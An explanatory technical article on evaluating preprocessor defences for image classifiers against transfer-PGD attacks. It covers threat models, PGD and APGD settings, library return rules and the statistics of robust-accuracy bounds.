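# Transfer-PGD attacks on preprocessor defences: what an attack built on the base classifier shows about the defended system

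## Preprocessor defences and the attackers they are tested against

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. When the input is a photograph, the altered copy usually looks identical to the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term, and proposals for defences followed. Preprocessor defences leave the image classifier unchanged but clean or transform each picture before it reaches the classifier, using methods such as JPEG compression, random resizing or a network trained to remove noise. In many papers, researchers test such a defence by computing attacks against the classifier alone and then running the resulting images through the full system, including the preprocessor.

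### The budget and the accuracies

Researchers fix how slight the alteration must be with a budget, written ε (epsilon), which caps the change to any pixel value. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, set out the usual conditions. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

- the classifier gives x + δ some label other than y,
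- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is most often the largest change to any single pixel value, and
- x + δ is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

A common budget is 8/255, which lets an attack change each pixel value by up to eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below 0. Some early defence papers measured the perturbation by its Euclidean length instead, so their budgets cannot be compared directly with this one.

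Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If a system gets 900 of 1,000 images right before an attack and 400 right after it, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 40%. Worst-case robust accuracy is stricter and counts only the images that the system classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) notes that finding the worst perturbation is generally intractable. Evaluators therefore run particular attacks and report the robust accuracy under those.

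Three letters cover the systems themselves. The base classifier f is the network that assigns the label, taken without any defence. The preprocessor g is whatever changes the image beforehand. The pipeline F is the two together:

F(x) = f(g(x))

The attacker changes x, the image that enters the pipeline, by at most ε. The output of g for the changed image may differ from its output for the original by less or more than ε.

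### What goes in front of the classifier

The simplest preprocessors are filters and compression. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested several in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, including JPEG compression and reducing each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels. If those levels are evenly spaced, they lie about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing a pixel from 110 to 118 then has no effect, because both values round to 109, but changing one from 124 to 132 moves the output from 109 to 146. Guo, Rana and colleagues also tested two heavier methods. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches drawn from a bank of a million clean ones, so the output contains none of the pixels the attacker changed.

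Other defences rely on random transformations. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299-pixel-square image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros, at a random offset, to 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and the attacker cannot tell in advance which one f will receive. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, replaced about a hundred pixels, mostly in the background, with randomly chosen neighbours, then smoothed the result with a wavelet filter. Designers can also combine transformations. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an ensemble that includes colour reduction, JPEG noise, swirls, zooms and injected noise, each weak on its own.

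A trained denoiser is a neural network that takes in an attacked image and outputs a cleaner one. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained one the obvious way, to match the clean image pixel by pixel. It reduced the noise, but on images attacked with a budget of 4/255 it raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 20.0%, because the remaining noise grew as it passed through the classifier's layers. A second denoiser, trained to reproduce the classifier's output on the clean image, raised accuracy on the same attacked images to 75.2%, about a point below its accuracy on clean images. It did this even though it left more pixel noise in the image than the attack had added.

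Generative purifiers replace the picture with one that a generative model could have produced. One version, summarised in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019), searches the outputs of a generative adversarial network for an image close to the input and passes that image to the classifier. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) uses a model that moves the input step by step towards more probable images. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which add enough noise to the input to mask the perturbation and then remove the noise in many small steps. Newer variants include *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise. Generative purifiers can be slow. Croce and colleagues measured the score-based purifier at 176 times the running time of the classifier alone.

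Preprocessor defences are appealing mainly because they need little or no training. The best-known alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier itself on attacked images, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets. The defence by Prakash and colleagues has three settings to tune and requires no retraining. The random layers used by Xie and colleagues also needed no training, and they lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points on clean images that every network in the test had classified correctly. Liao and colleagues did have to train their defence, but they used 30,000 clean images for fewer than 30 epochs (passes through the data), while the adversarially trained network they compared it with used 1.2 million images for about 200 epochs.

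A preprocessor trained for one classifier can also protect another. With the denoiser that Liao and colleagues had trained around Inception v3, a ResNet had 75.8% accuracy under attack with a budget of 4/255, compared with 76.1% with a denoiser trained for the ResNet itself. A preprocessor can also be added to a classifier that already has another defence. A contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference drew 107 defence teams. The denoiser came first, and random resizing and padding in front of an adversarially trained network came second. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers' report, lists the second-place method's advantages as no extra training, very little extra computation and compatibility with other defences.

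### What the attacker knows

A robust accuracy means little until one knows what the attacker had to work with. For a pipeline F, four cases matter:

1. The attacker has only a look-alike model, perhaps one trained on similar data, and hopes that whatever breaks it will break F too.
2. The attacker has the exact base classifier f, weights included, but makes no use of g.
3. The attacker has the whole pipeline, and if g is random, also the values it will draw.
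4. The attacker has the whole pipeline except those random draws.

If g involves no randomness, the last two cases are the same. If it does, an attacker who could predict the random values drawn at test time would be unrealistically strong. The strongest attacker considered by both Croce and colleagues and Boytsov and colleagues knows every weight but not those values. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, include an intermediate attacker who knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but not its parameters.

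Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack that changes an image in small steps to raise a classifier's loss, bringing the total change back within the budget after each step. Transfer-PGD runs PGD on the base classifier f alone and scores the resulting images on the defended system F. It requires the weights of f but no information about the preprocessor g, so an attacker needs at least the exact base classifier to run it. An attacker who knows the whole pipeline can run it too, and may have reasons to.

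The literature has no settled name for this attacker. "Grey-box" comes from Guo and colleagues, who define it as access to the model's architecture and parameters without awareness of the defence. Carlini and Wagner introduced "oblivious", with "zero-knowledge" as their formal term, in work on detectors, which flag adversarial images instead of cleaning them. "Non-adaptive" distinguishes the attack from an adaptive one, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), also discussing detectors, uses "black-box" for an attacker unaware of the defence, though elsewhere the term usually means no access to the model's weights.

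| Work | Name for an attack on the undefended classifier |
|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | grey-box |
| Xie and colleagues | vanilla |
| Liao and colleagues | white-box, with a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper term |
| Prakash and colleagues | white-box in the introduction, black-box under a table of results |
| Carlini and Wagner | zero-knowledge, oblivious |
| *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* | preprocessor-blind |
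| *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* | black-box |

The term "grey-box" is no more reliable than the other labels. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, uses it only for attackers with partial knowledge of the classifier, such as its training data. Readers therefore learn little from the label on a results table and have to find out which network the attack's gradients came from.

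### Where the setup came from

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that perturbations computed for one network also caused errors in others, including networks trained on different data. This property is called transferability. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the interest in it to black-box attacks, where an attacker who cannot inspect the target model can build the images on a substitute. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial explanation. It found that the boundaries between classes in two separately trained models lie close together, so a perturbation that crosses one will often cross the other.

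Between November 2017 and January 2018, papers by Guo, Xie, Liao, Prakash and their colleagues used transfer differently, with the pipeline's own classifier, minus the preprocessor, as the substitute. Xie and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong optimisation method, against Inception v3 and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Randomly resizing and padding the same images before classification raised accuracy to 96.9%. Prakash and colleagues reported that their defence raised a ResNet's accuracy against that attack from 4.8% to 92.7%. Guo and colleagues got more modest results. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops recovered the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images, when the most they could expect was 76%.

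None of the four relied on PGD itself, though some used closely related attacks. Prakash and colleagues left it out because, they said, it did not scale well to large images. Within a few months, however, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran PGD on ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Later evaluations of preprocessor defences, including that of the score-based purifier, regularly used PGD on the bare classifier.

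The four teams gave some consideration to the stronger attacker. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the random layers and built their images against one or several fixed patterns. Prakash and colleagues warned that attackers could easily get past a differentiable preprocessor by taking gradients straight through it, so they chose a non-differentiable one. Guo and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They argued that a random, non-differentiable g would be hard to attack even for someone who knew all of it, but their grey-box tests did not check this because the attacker in them never tries to attack g.

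One argument for testing this way came from Liao and colleagues, who thought white-box attacks were unlikely against real systems and that resisting black-box attacks therefore mattered more. Athalye and Carlini replied that a serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place and try to get around it. Even in the black-box threat model, they argued, the attacker can know that a defence exists and lacks only its exact parameters. They wrote that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as the weakest of three, to be used as a first test. A defence that failed this test would also fail against the two stronger attackers, and they expected passing it to be trivial.

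By 2022, Croce and colleagues could take for granted that the attacker knows the defence and its parameters, but they still included transfer attacks among their methods. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that it might be possible to defend against transferred attacks even when a model remains vulnerable to direct ones. A preprocessor could have this effect. What, then, can we conclude about a pipeline that still classifies 70% of its images correctly under transfer-PGD?

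## How PGD builds the attack on the base classifier

The result depends partly on how well the attacker ran PGD. With a poor step size or too few steps, PGD fails on many images where a better run would have fooled the same classifier. Some choices matter a great deal when the images go through the defended system F, even though they make no difference when the base classifier f is tested directly.

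### One update, repeated

For an image x with correct label y, PGD repeats a single update:

x ← Proj(x + α · sign ∇L(f(x), y))

The loss L rises as the output of f moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step size α. Proj then limits each value to within ε of the original image and to the range from 0 to 1. In transfer-PGD, the formula does not include the preprocessor g.

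A classifier with four pixels and two classes is small enough to follow by hand. Its score is

s(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄ − 1.7

and a positive score means the correct label. The clean image x = (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) scores 1.8 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.4 − 1.7 = 0.3. Suppose the attacker has a budget of ε = 0.1, takes steps of α = 0.025 and uses −s as the loss. The gradient of the loss is (−3, 1, −3, 1) everywhere, so each step darkens pixels 1 and 3 by 0.025 and brightens pixels 2 and 4 by the same amount. That lowers the score by 0.025 × (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 0.2.

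| Steps taken | Image | Score on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.600, 0.400, 0.400) | 0.3 |
| 1 | (0.575, 0.625, 0.375, 0.425) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.550, 0.650, 0.350, 0.450) | −0.1 |
| 3 | (0.525, 0.675, 0.325, 0.475) | −0.3 |
| 4 | (0.500, 0.700, 0.300, 0.500) | −0.5 |

The classifier misclassifies the image from the second step on. After the fourth step, every pixel has changed by the full perturbation budget. A fifth step would lead to (0.475, 0.725, 0.275, 0.525), and the projection would return the image to its values after the fourth step. Clipping has no effect because no value reaches 0 or 1.

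The example also shows why PGD uses the sign of the gradient. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that no pixel moves more than 0.025, would move pixels 2 and 4 only a third as far as the others. It would lower the score by about 0.17, instead of the 0.2 from the sign step. The budget caps each pixel separately, so moving the less influential pixels less does not allow the others to move further.

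### Starting points, steps and restarts

The run above started from the clean image. Without a random start, PGD is essentially an older attack, the basic iterative method, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). With a random start, PGD first shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, so it begins at x + U(−ε, ε) in the notation of *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper on a software library of attacks.

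On the four-pixel classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so every run with enough steps ends in the same corner, wherever it starts. The loss of a real network has many local peaks, and a run can get stuck on a low one. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several random points and keep the image with the highest loss, as Boytsov and colleagues did. Most attacks benefit from such restarts, especially against networks trained for robustness, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

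The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together. A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget and belongs at the other must travel 2ε, which takes eight steps of ε/4. Short or badly scaled runs have made several published defences look more robust than they were. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) retested an ensemble of networks that had originally been tested with 10 steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. The original test of another defence left out the sign and moved along the raw gradient, which was so small that the attack made little progress. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign and doubled the steps to 100, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1%. Both retests used only 100 images, but that is enough to show drops this large.

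Adding steps helps only up to a point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few steps. Their variant, APGD, adjusts the step size during the run. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel across the whole budget, and checks its progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving it resumes from the highest-loss image so far. Each step also uses momentum, carrying over a quarter of the previous movement.

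Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist attack. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On average, APGD left 54.0% robust accuracy, only slightly below the 54.8% left by the version of PGD that was most often strongest, which used momentum and steps of ε/4. The main benefit of APGD is that its step size needs no tuning, which removes the risk of choosing a bad one.

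### The loss and the goal

A network with many classes produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and converts these into probabilities. Most attackers use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that f assigns to the correct class. Its gradient is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summing over the wrong classes i,

where z_i is the logit of class i. If f is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. The computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, the pixels do not move.

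Croce and Hein showed this on a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD achieved little. They then divided all the logits by a constant, which does not change the labels the network assigns, and the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss uses logits instead of probabilities. It is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when f makes a mistake. With logits of 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two others, it is 3 − 5 = −2. Multiplying all three logits by ten would make it −20, so a designer can still distort this loss by rescaling. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example,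 DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and rescaling the logits doesn't change it. DLR needs at least three classes, so it would not work on the four-pixel classifier.

Each of these losses can serve an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong class t and pushes f towards it, for instance by lowering the cross-entropy for t instead of raising it for y. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), a study of a defence based on JPEG compression, used PGD in this form. An attacker who only wants mistakes can also run a targeted attack against several classes in turn and keep whatever works. This is thorough but slow. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways:

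| Attack on the network itself | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| APGD, cross-entropy first, then DLR (their improved version) | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

On a network for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap between cross-entropy and targeted DLR grew from 3 points to more than 5.

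These results rank the losses by how often they fool the attacked network. The ranking may not hold for transfer, which also depends on how far the image moves past the decision boundary. Cross-entropy is well suited to moving it further, because its gradient is weakest while f is confidently right and grows as p_y falls. DLR measures the wrong class's lead relative to the other logits, so increasing DLR does not necessarily widen that lead.

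A result from Pintor and colleagues fits this explanation. They computed attacks on a network without its JPEG compression, then tested the resulting images with the compression in place. The defended system kept 70% robust accuracy under APGD with the DLR loss, but only 51% under APGD with cross-entropy. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the test used only 100 images and the system also contained a layer that distorts the network's outputs. Still, it is a good reason to try more than one loss before transferring an attack.

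### Which image the attack returns

PGD produces a new image at each step, and the attacker has to choose one to keep. When f is also the system under test, any image that f gets wrong will do, so the attacker can save time by stopping at the first one. In the four-pixel example, the attacker would stop after two steps, with a score of −0.1. Two more steps would lower the score to −0.5, but the attack would still count as one success.

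Now put a preprocessor in front that halves whatever the attacker added. No real preprocessor can do exactly this, since it would need to know the clean image, and an averaging filter would treat these four pixels more harshly. But it shows what happens when part of a perturbation survives:

| Image returned | Perturbation per pixel | Score on f | Score after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success, two steps | 0.05 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
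| Full run, four steps | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The image from the full run still fools the pipeline, but the image from the early stop does not. Both came from the same attack on the same classifier, within the same budget. An evaluator who tested only the early-stopped image would have credited the preprocessor with defeating the attack, even though that image used only half the allowed perturbation.

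Some attacks stop near the boundary by design. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that cause the largest error within a fixed budget, such as PGD, from those that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It ranks attacks by how small their successful perturbations are, which is a sensible measure of efficiency but close to the opposite of what a transfer test needs. The designers of the JPEG defence had used DeepFool, an attack of the second kind. When Pintor and colleagues transferred DeepFool's images to their JPEG system, the system labelled 74% of them correctly, more than under either version of APGD.

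Pintor and colleagues found a related problem in the defaults of four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). The PGD code returned the last image of the run, even if f classified that image correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. The last image is the best one on the four-pixel classifier, where the loss only rises, but it may not be on a network with a jagged loss. In one such case, the code discarded a successful attack for 23% of the images. Cinà and colleagues still described this behaviour as typical in 2025.

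AutoAttack, a suite that combines two versions of APGD with two other attacks, follows a different rule. By default, it returns the clean image if every attack fails or if f already misclassified that image. This doesn't affect an evaluation of f, because a failed attack counts as a failure whichever image is returned, and an image that f already misclassifies counts as an error. But a pipeline may classify both kinds of image differently from f.

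For example, with a smaller budget of ε = 0.03 on the four-pixel classifier, the best attack lowers the score only from 0.3 to 0.06. f still classifies the image correctly, so AutoAttack's rule would return the clean image. Suppose g darkens every pixel by 0.025, which lowers any score by 0.1. The clean image then scores 0.2 on the pipeline F, and F passes the test. The attacked image that the rule discarded would have scored −0.04, so the test misses an attack that fails on f but works on F.

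As Croce and Hein describe it, APGD returns the highest-loss image it has found. By default, the Torchattacks version instead returns the latest image in the run that f misclassified, or the clean image if the attack failed. It skips images that f already misclassifies and restarts only on images where the attack has not yet succeeded. The `best_loss` setting makes it return the highest-loss image for every input, but the ordinary call to the attack does not use this setting, so users have to call an inner function to switch it on.

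Pintor and colleagues recommend the stricter fix of tracking every image in the run and returning the one that does best against the target model. In a transfer test the target is F, so the evaluator would have to run the pipeline on each intermediate image. That can take a long time with a slow purifier, and it goes beyond plain transfer-PGD because the attacker now uses the defended system's outputs. The evaluator can avoid both problems by keeping the image with the highest loss on f.

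### The SODEF case

A re-evaluation of SODEF, a defence that Kang and colleagues proposed in 2021, shows the effect of the return rule. SODEF inserts a layer between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that assigns the label, and leaves the input unchanged. The layer solves a differential equation with stable equilibrium points, which are meant to keep small disturbances from growing. SODEF is therefore related to preprocessor defences, and a transfer test uses the plain network, without that layer, as f.

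The plain network here was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Kang and colleagues reported that SODEF raised its robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. They ran AutoAttack directly on SODEF and also transferred its attacks from the plain network. Croce and colleagues repeated the transfer on 1,000 images, then replaced AutoAttack with APGD, which they ran for 100 steps on every image, maximising the loss throughout.

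| Images computed on the plain network by | Scored on | Budget 8/255 per pixel | Budget 0.5 in Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | plain network | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| AutoAttack | SODEF | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| APGD, highest-loss images | SODEF | 52.2% | 58.2% |

Under transferred AutoAttack, SODEF classified 609 of 1,000 images correctly, 7 points more than the plain network's 539. AutoAttack had failed on those 539 images, so SODEF received them unaltered, along with any that the plain network had misclassified from the start. If SODEF labelled the 539 clean images correctly, they made up most of its 609 correct answers. In a test like this, the defended system can score below the plain network only by getting clean images wrong.

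The two attacks differed in more than the return rule. Croce and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy, margin and targeted DLR losses and counted a success if any of the resulting images fooled SODEF, so some of the 8.7-point drop may come from the extra attempts. They also list SODEF among the defences that weaken the underlying network, but the evidence is slight. The difference is 17 images in 1,000 for one budget and 9 for the other, so it is safer to say only that the reported gain disappeared.

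### Which network to attack

Which of these mistakes does the most damage depends on f. Pintor and colleagues ran the same 100-step PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and measured robust accuracies of 0% and 48%. PGD rarely fails on an ordinary network, so the software substitutes few clean images and the main danger is stopping too early. With an adversarially trained network, PGD fails much more often, and the substituted clean images become the main problem. The CIFAR-10 network that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked has an accuracy of 92.44% on clean images and 67.29% under their strongest single attack. Under AutoAttack's return rule, that attack would pass on about three-quarters of the test set unperturbed: the 67% it could not break and the 8% the network already misclassified.

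A transfer test is simplest when the classifier is frozen. Boytsov and colleagues, for example, trained a denoising network in front of a classifier whose weights they kept fixed. The f under attack is then identical to the f inside the pipeline, so if the same images do less damage to F than to f, the preprocessor must be the reason. They also put the denoiser in front of adversarially trained classifiers. In that case, much of the pipeline's robust accuracy may come from f, and the preprocessor's contribution is only the improvement over f alone. If the pipeline has 60% robust accuracy, that improvement is 60 points when f alone has 0%, but only 2 points when f alone has 58%.

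A designer may retrain the classifier on preprocessed images so that it adapts to blur or compression, or train the classifier and preprocessor together. In three of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined, an auxiliary network was trained jointly with the classifier. After such training, either the original or the retrained classifier could be called the undefended model. The original is no longer part of the pipeline, so an attack on it targets only a similar network. The retrained one is the true base classifier, but the pipeline gives it only preprocessed images, while PGD without g gives it raw ones. If it misclassifies 20% of the raw images before any attack, AutoAttack will by default return those images unchanged. The pipeline may well classify them correctly, and they would then count towards its robust accuracy without having been attacked. Readers can't tell which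 network was attacked if a paper mentions only "the undefended model".

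## How the images are scored on the pipeline, and what the score can prove

A pipeline that still classifies 70% of its images correctly under transfer-PGD has a worst-case robust accuracy of at most 70%. That accuracy could be as low as 0%, and a transfer test alone cannot narrow the range.

### One perturbation per image

For an image x with correct label y, let c(δ) be 1 if F(x + δ) = y and 0 if the pipeline gives any other label. Worst-case robust accuracy counts the image only if the smallest value of c(δ) within the budget is 1. Transfer-PGD supplies one allowed perturbation, δ_T. The smallest value over a set cannot exceed the value at one member of the set, so

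min c(δ) ≤ c(δ_T)

Averaging both sides over the test images gives the bound:

worst-case robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under transfer-PGD

The proof holds whether the attacker computed δ_T on f, on F or on an unrelated network, or drew it at random. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. Croce and colleagues warn that a loose bound can create a false sense of security.

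If F misclassifies a transferred image, the pipeline has really failed on an allowed input, even though the attacker never looked at g. An image that F classifies correctly shows only that F withstands that one image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 whole-number levels for each, so the number of allowed images can have as many as 3,780 digits. Transfer-PGD tries one of them, or a handful with restarts.

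A lower bound would need a proof that covers all of these images at once. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) prefer such proofs where they exist. They add that most proof techniques work only on networks designed for them, and that each proof covers only the images it was computed for. For other defences, the best evidence of robustness is that determined attackers tried and failed. A failed transfer-PGD attack is weak evidence by that standard, because it does not target the preprocessor. Carlini and colleagues also report that Carlini and Wagner came to regret not stating the limited purpose of their oblivious attacker, and asked others not to cite the 2017 paper in support of that threat model.

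Because the proof applies to one image at a time, an evaluator can pool several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them fools F on it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling and recommends it over quoting the result of the single most successful attack. Suppose ten attacks each fool the pipeline on a different 100 of 1,000 images. Each attack alone leaves 90% accuracy, but together they break every image, so worst-case robust accuracy on this test set is 0%. Real attacks overlap much more, and Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the pooled figure.

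The pool can also include attacks that used a smaller budget, since a perturbation that stays within 0.2 also stays within 0.6. For the same reason, worst-case robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, nevertheless reported an attack on handwritten digits that succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) listed this among the signs of a faulty experiment. He also objected that DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average accuracy over many attacks, since no attacker would choose an attack at random.

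### When a success counts

The bound holds only if δ_T is an allowed perturbation, and the evaluator has to measure δ_T at the input of the pipeline. Suppose again that g halves whatever the attacker added. A perturbation of 16/255 then shrinks to 8/255 before it reaches f. If the budget is 8/255, an evaluator who measured the perturbation at the input of f would accept an image that used twice the budget.

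Saving the images can also push them over the perturbation budget. PGD works with fractional pixel values, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, rounding to the nearest whole number keeps each pixel within the budget, because the original pixel and both ends of its allowed range are whole numbers. A budget of 0.03 corresponds to 7.65 levels, so a pixel that has moved the full distance rounds to a change of 8 and exceeds the budget. If the attack code doesn't clip pixels to the valid range, a pixel at 252 can reach 260, which some software stores as 4. Saving as JPEG is worse, since the compression shifts pixels in ways the attacker did not choose and acts as a second preprocessor. The safest procedure is to save in a lossless format, reload the files, check the budget and then score the reloaded images. This also catches cases where rounding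 undoes a success that only just crossed the decision boundary.

The perturbation must also leave the true label unchanged. Researchers rarely check this for each image, and instead choose a budget small enough that a person would still name the same object. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for testing CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times the usual size, and for going as high as 0.6 elsewhere. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey square, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. No classifier could do better than guess on these squares, so its errors would not show whether the defence works.

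The bound holds exactly for the images in the test set, but extending it to other images of the same kind requires a large enough sample. Suppose a pipeline classifies 420 of 500 attacked images correctly, or 84%. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 500), about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80.8% to 87.2%. The evaluator can cautiously claim that worst-case robust accuracy on such images is at most about 87%. If a second pipeline scored 81% on a different random sample of 500, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and the evaluator couldn't tell which pipeline was better. Testing both on the same images usually gives a more precise comparison.

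Evaluators tend to use small samples when a purifier is slow. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used a fixed random subset of 512 images. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier directly, starting from 64 images, and reported a lowest accuracy of 21.9%, or 14 images. That figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Random starting points can also make the attack's success rate vary between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a simple one-step attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. He argued that, given this spread, many of the differences in DEEPSEC's tables would not be statistically significant. An evaluator can measure the spread by repeating transfer-PGD with new random starts, then pool the runs to get a tighter bound.

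### Which images the success rate counts

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and the rate depends on which images are in the denominator. Suppose a pipeline gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and 840 right under attack. It makes 160 errors under attack, so the success rate over all images is 16%. But the pipeline already misclassified 100 images when they were clean. If the 840 are all among the original 900, the attack changed 60 correct answers into wrong ones, and the success rate over the images the pipeline originally got right is 60/900, or 6.7%.

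The totals alone do not show whether the 840 all lie among the 900. An attack can push an image that the pipeline had misclassified back to the right label, especially when the attacker computed it on another system. Suppose this happened to 20 images:

| | All 840 among the 900 | 820 among the 900, 20 among the other 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 84% | 84% |
| Success rate over all images | 16% | 16% |
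| Success rate over clean-correct images | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Best bound on worst-case robust accuracy | 84% | 82% |

The bound drops to 82% in the second case because leaving an image unchanged is also within the budget. The pipeline fails on those 20 images even when they are unperturbed, so they can't count towards worst-case robust accuracy. An evaluator can compute every figure in the table from the clean and attacked results for each image, but not from the totals alone.

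Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image. Clean-correct scoring, which counts only images classified correctly before the attack, isolates the damage done by the attack, so it suits studies of attacks. It is less suitable for judging a defence, because a defence that ruins clean accuracy removes its own hardest images from the denominator.

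A calculation in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* happens to illustrate the problem. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to 1. An undefended classifier that uses the number's sign gets 84.1% of clean inputs right, and 59.4% of those stay right under the worst shift. Adding a preprocessor that shifts each input by a random amount averaging 1 lowers clean accuracy to 71.1% but raises the share of correct answers that survive the attack to 70.4%. By that measure, the defence adds 11 points of robustness. But multiplying the two percentages gives 50% for both systems, so the defended classifier gets as many inputs right under attack as the undefended one, and fewer without an attack.

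DEEPSEC replayed images from an undefended model on the defended ones, but calculated success rates using only the images that had fooled the undefended model. Carlini compared two attacks that push a network towards the class it considers least likely, one in a single step and the other in many. Against one defended network, the single-step attack succeeded on about 52 of 134 images (39%) and the iterative attack on 163 of 1,000 (16.3%). The percentages make the single-step attack look more than twice as strong, even though it had fewer successes.

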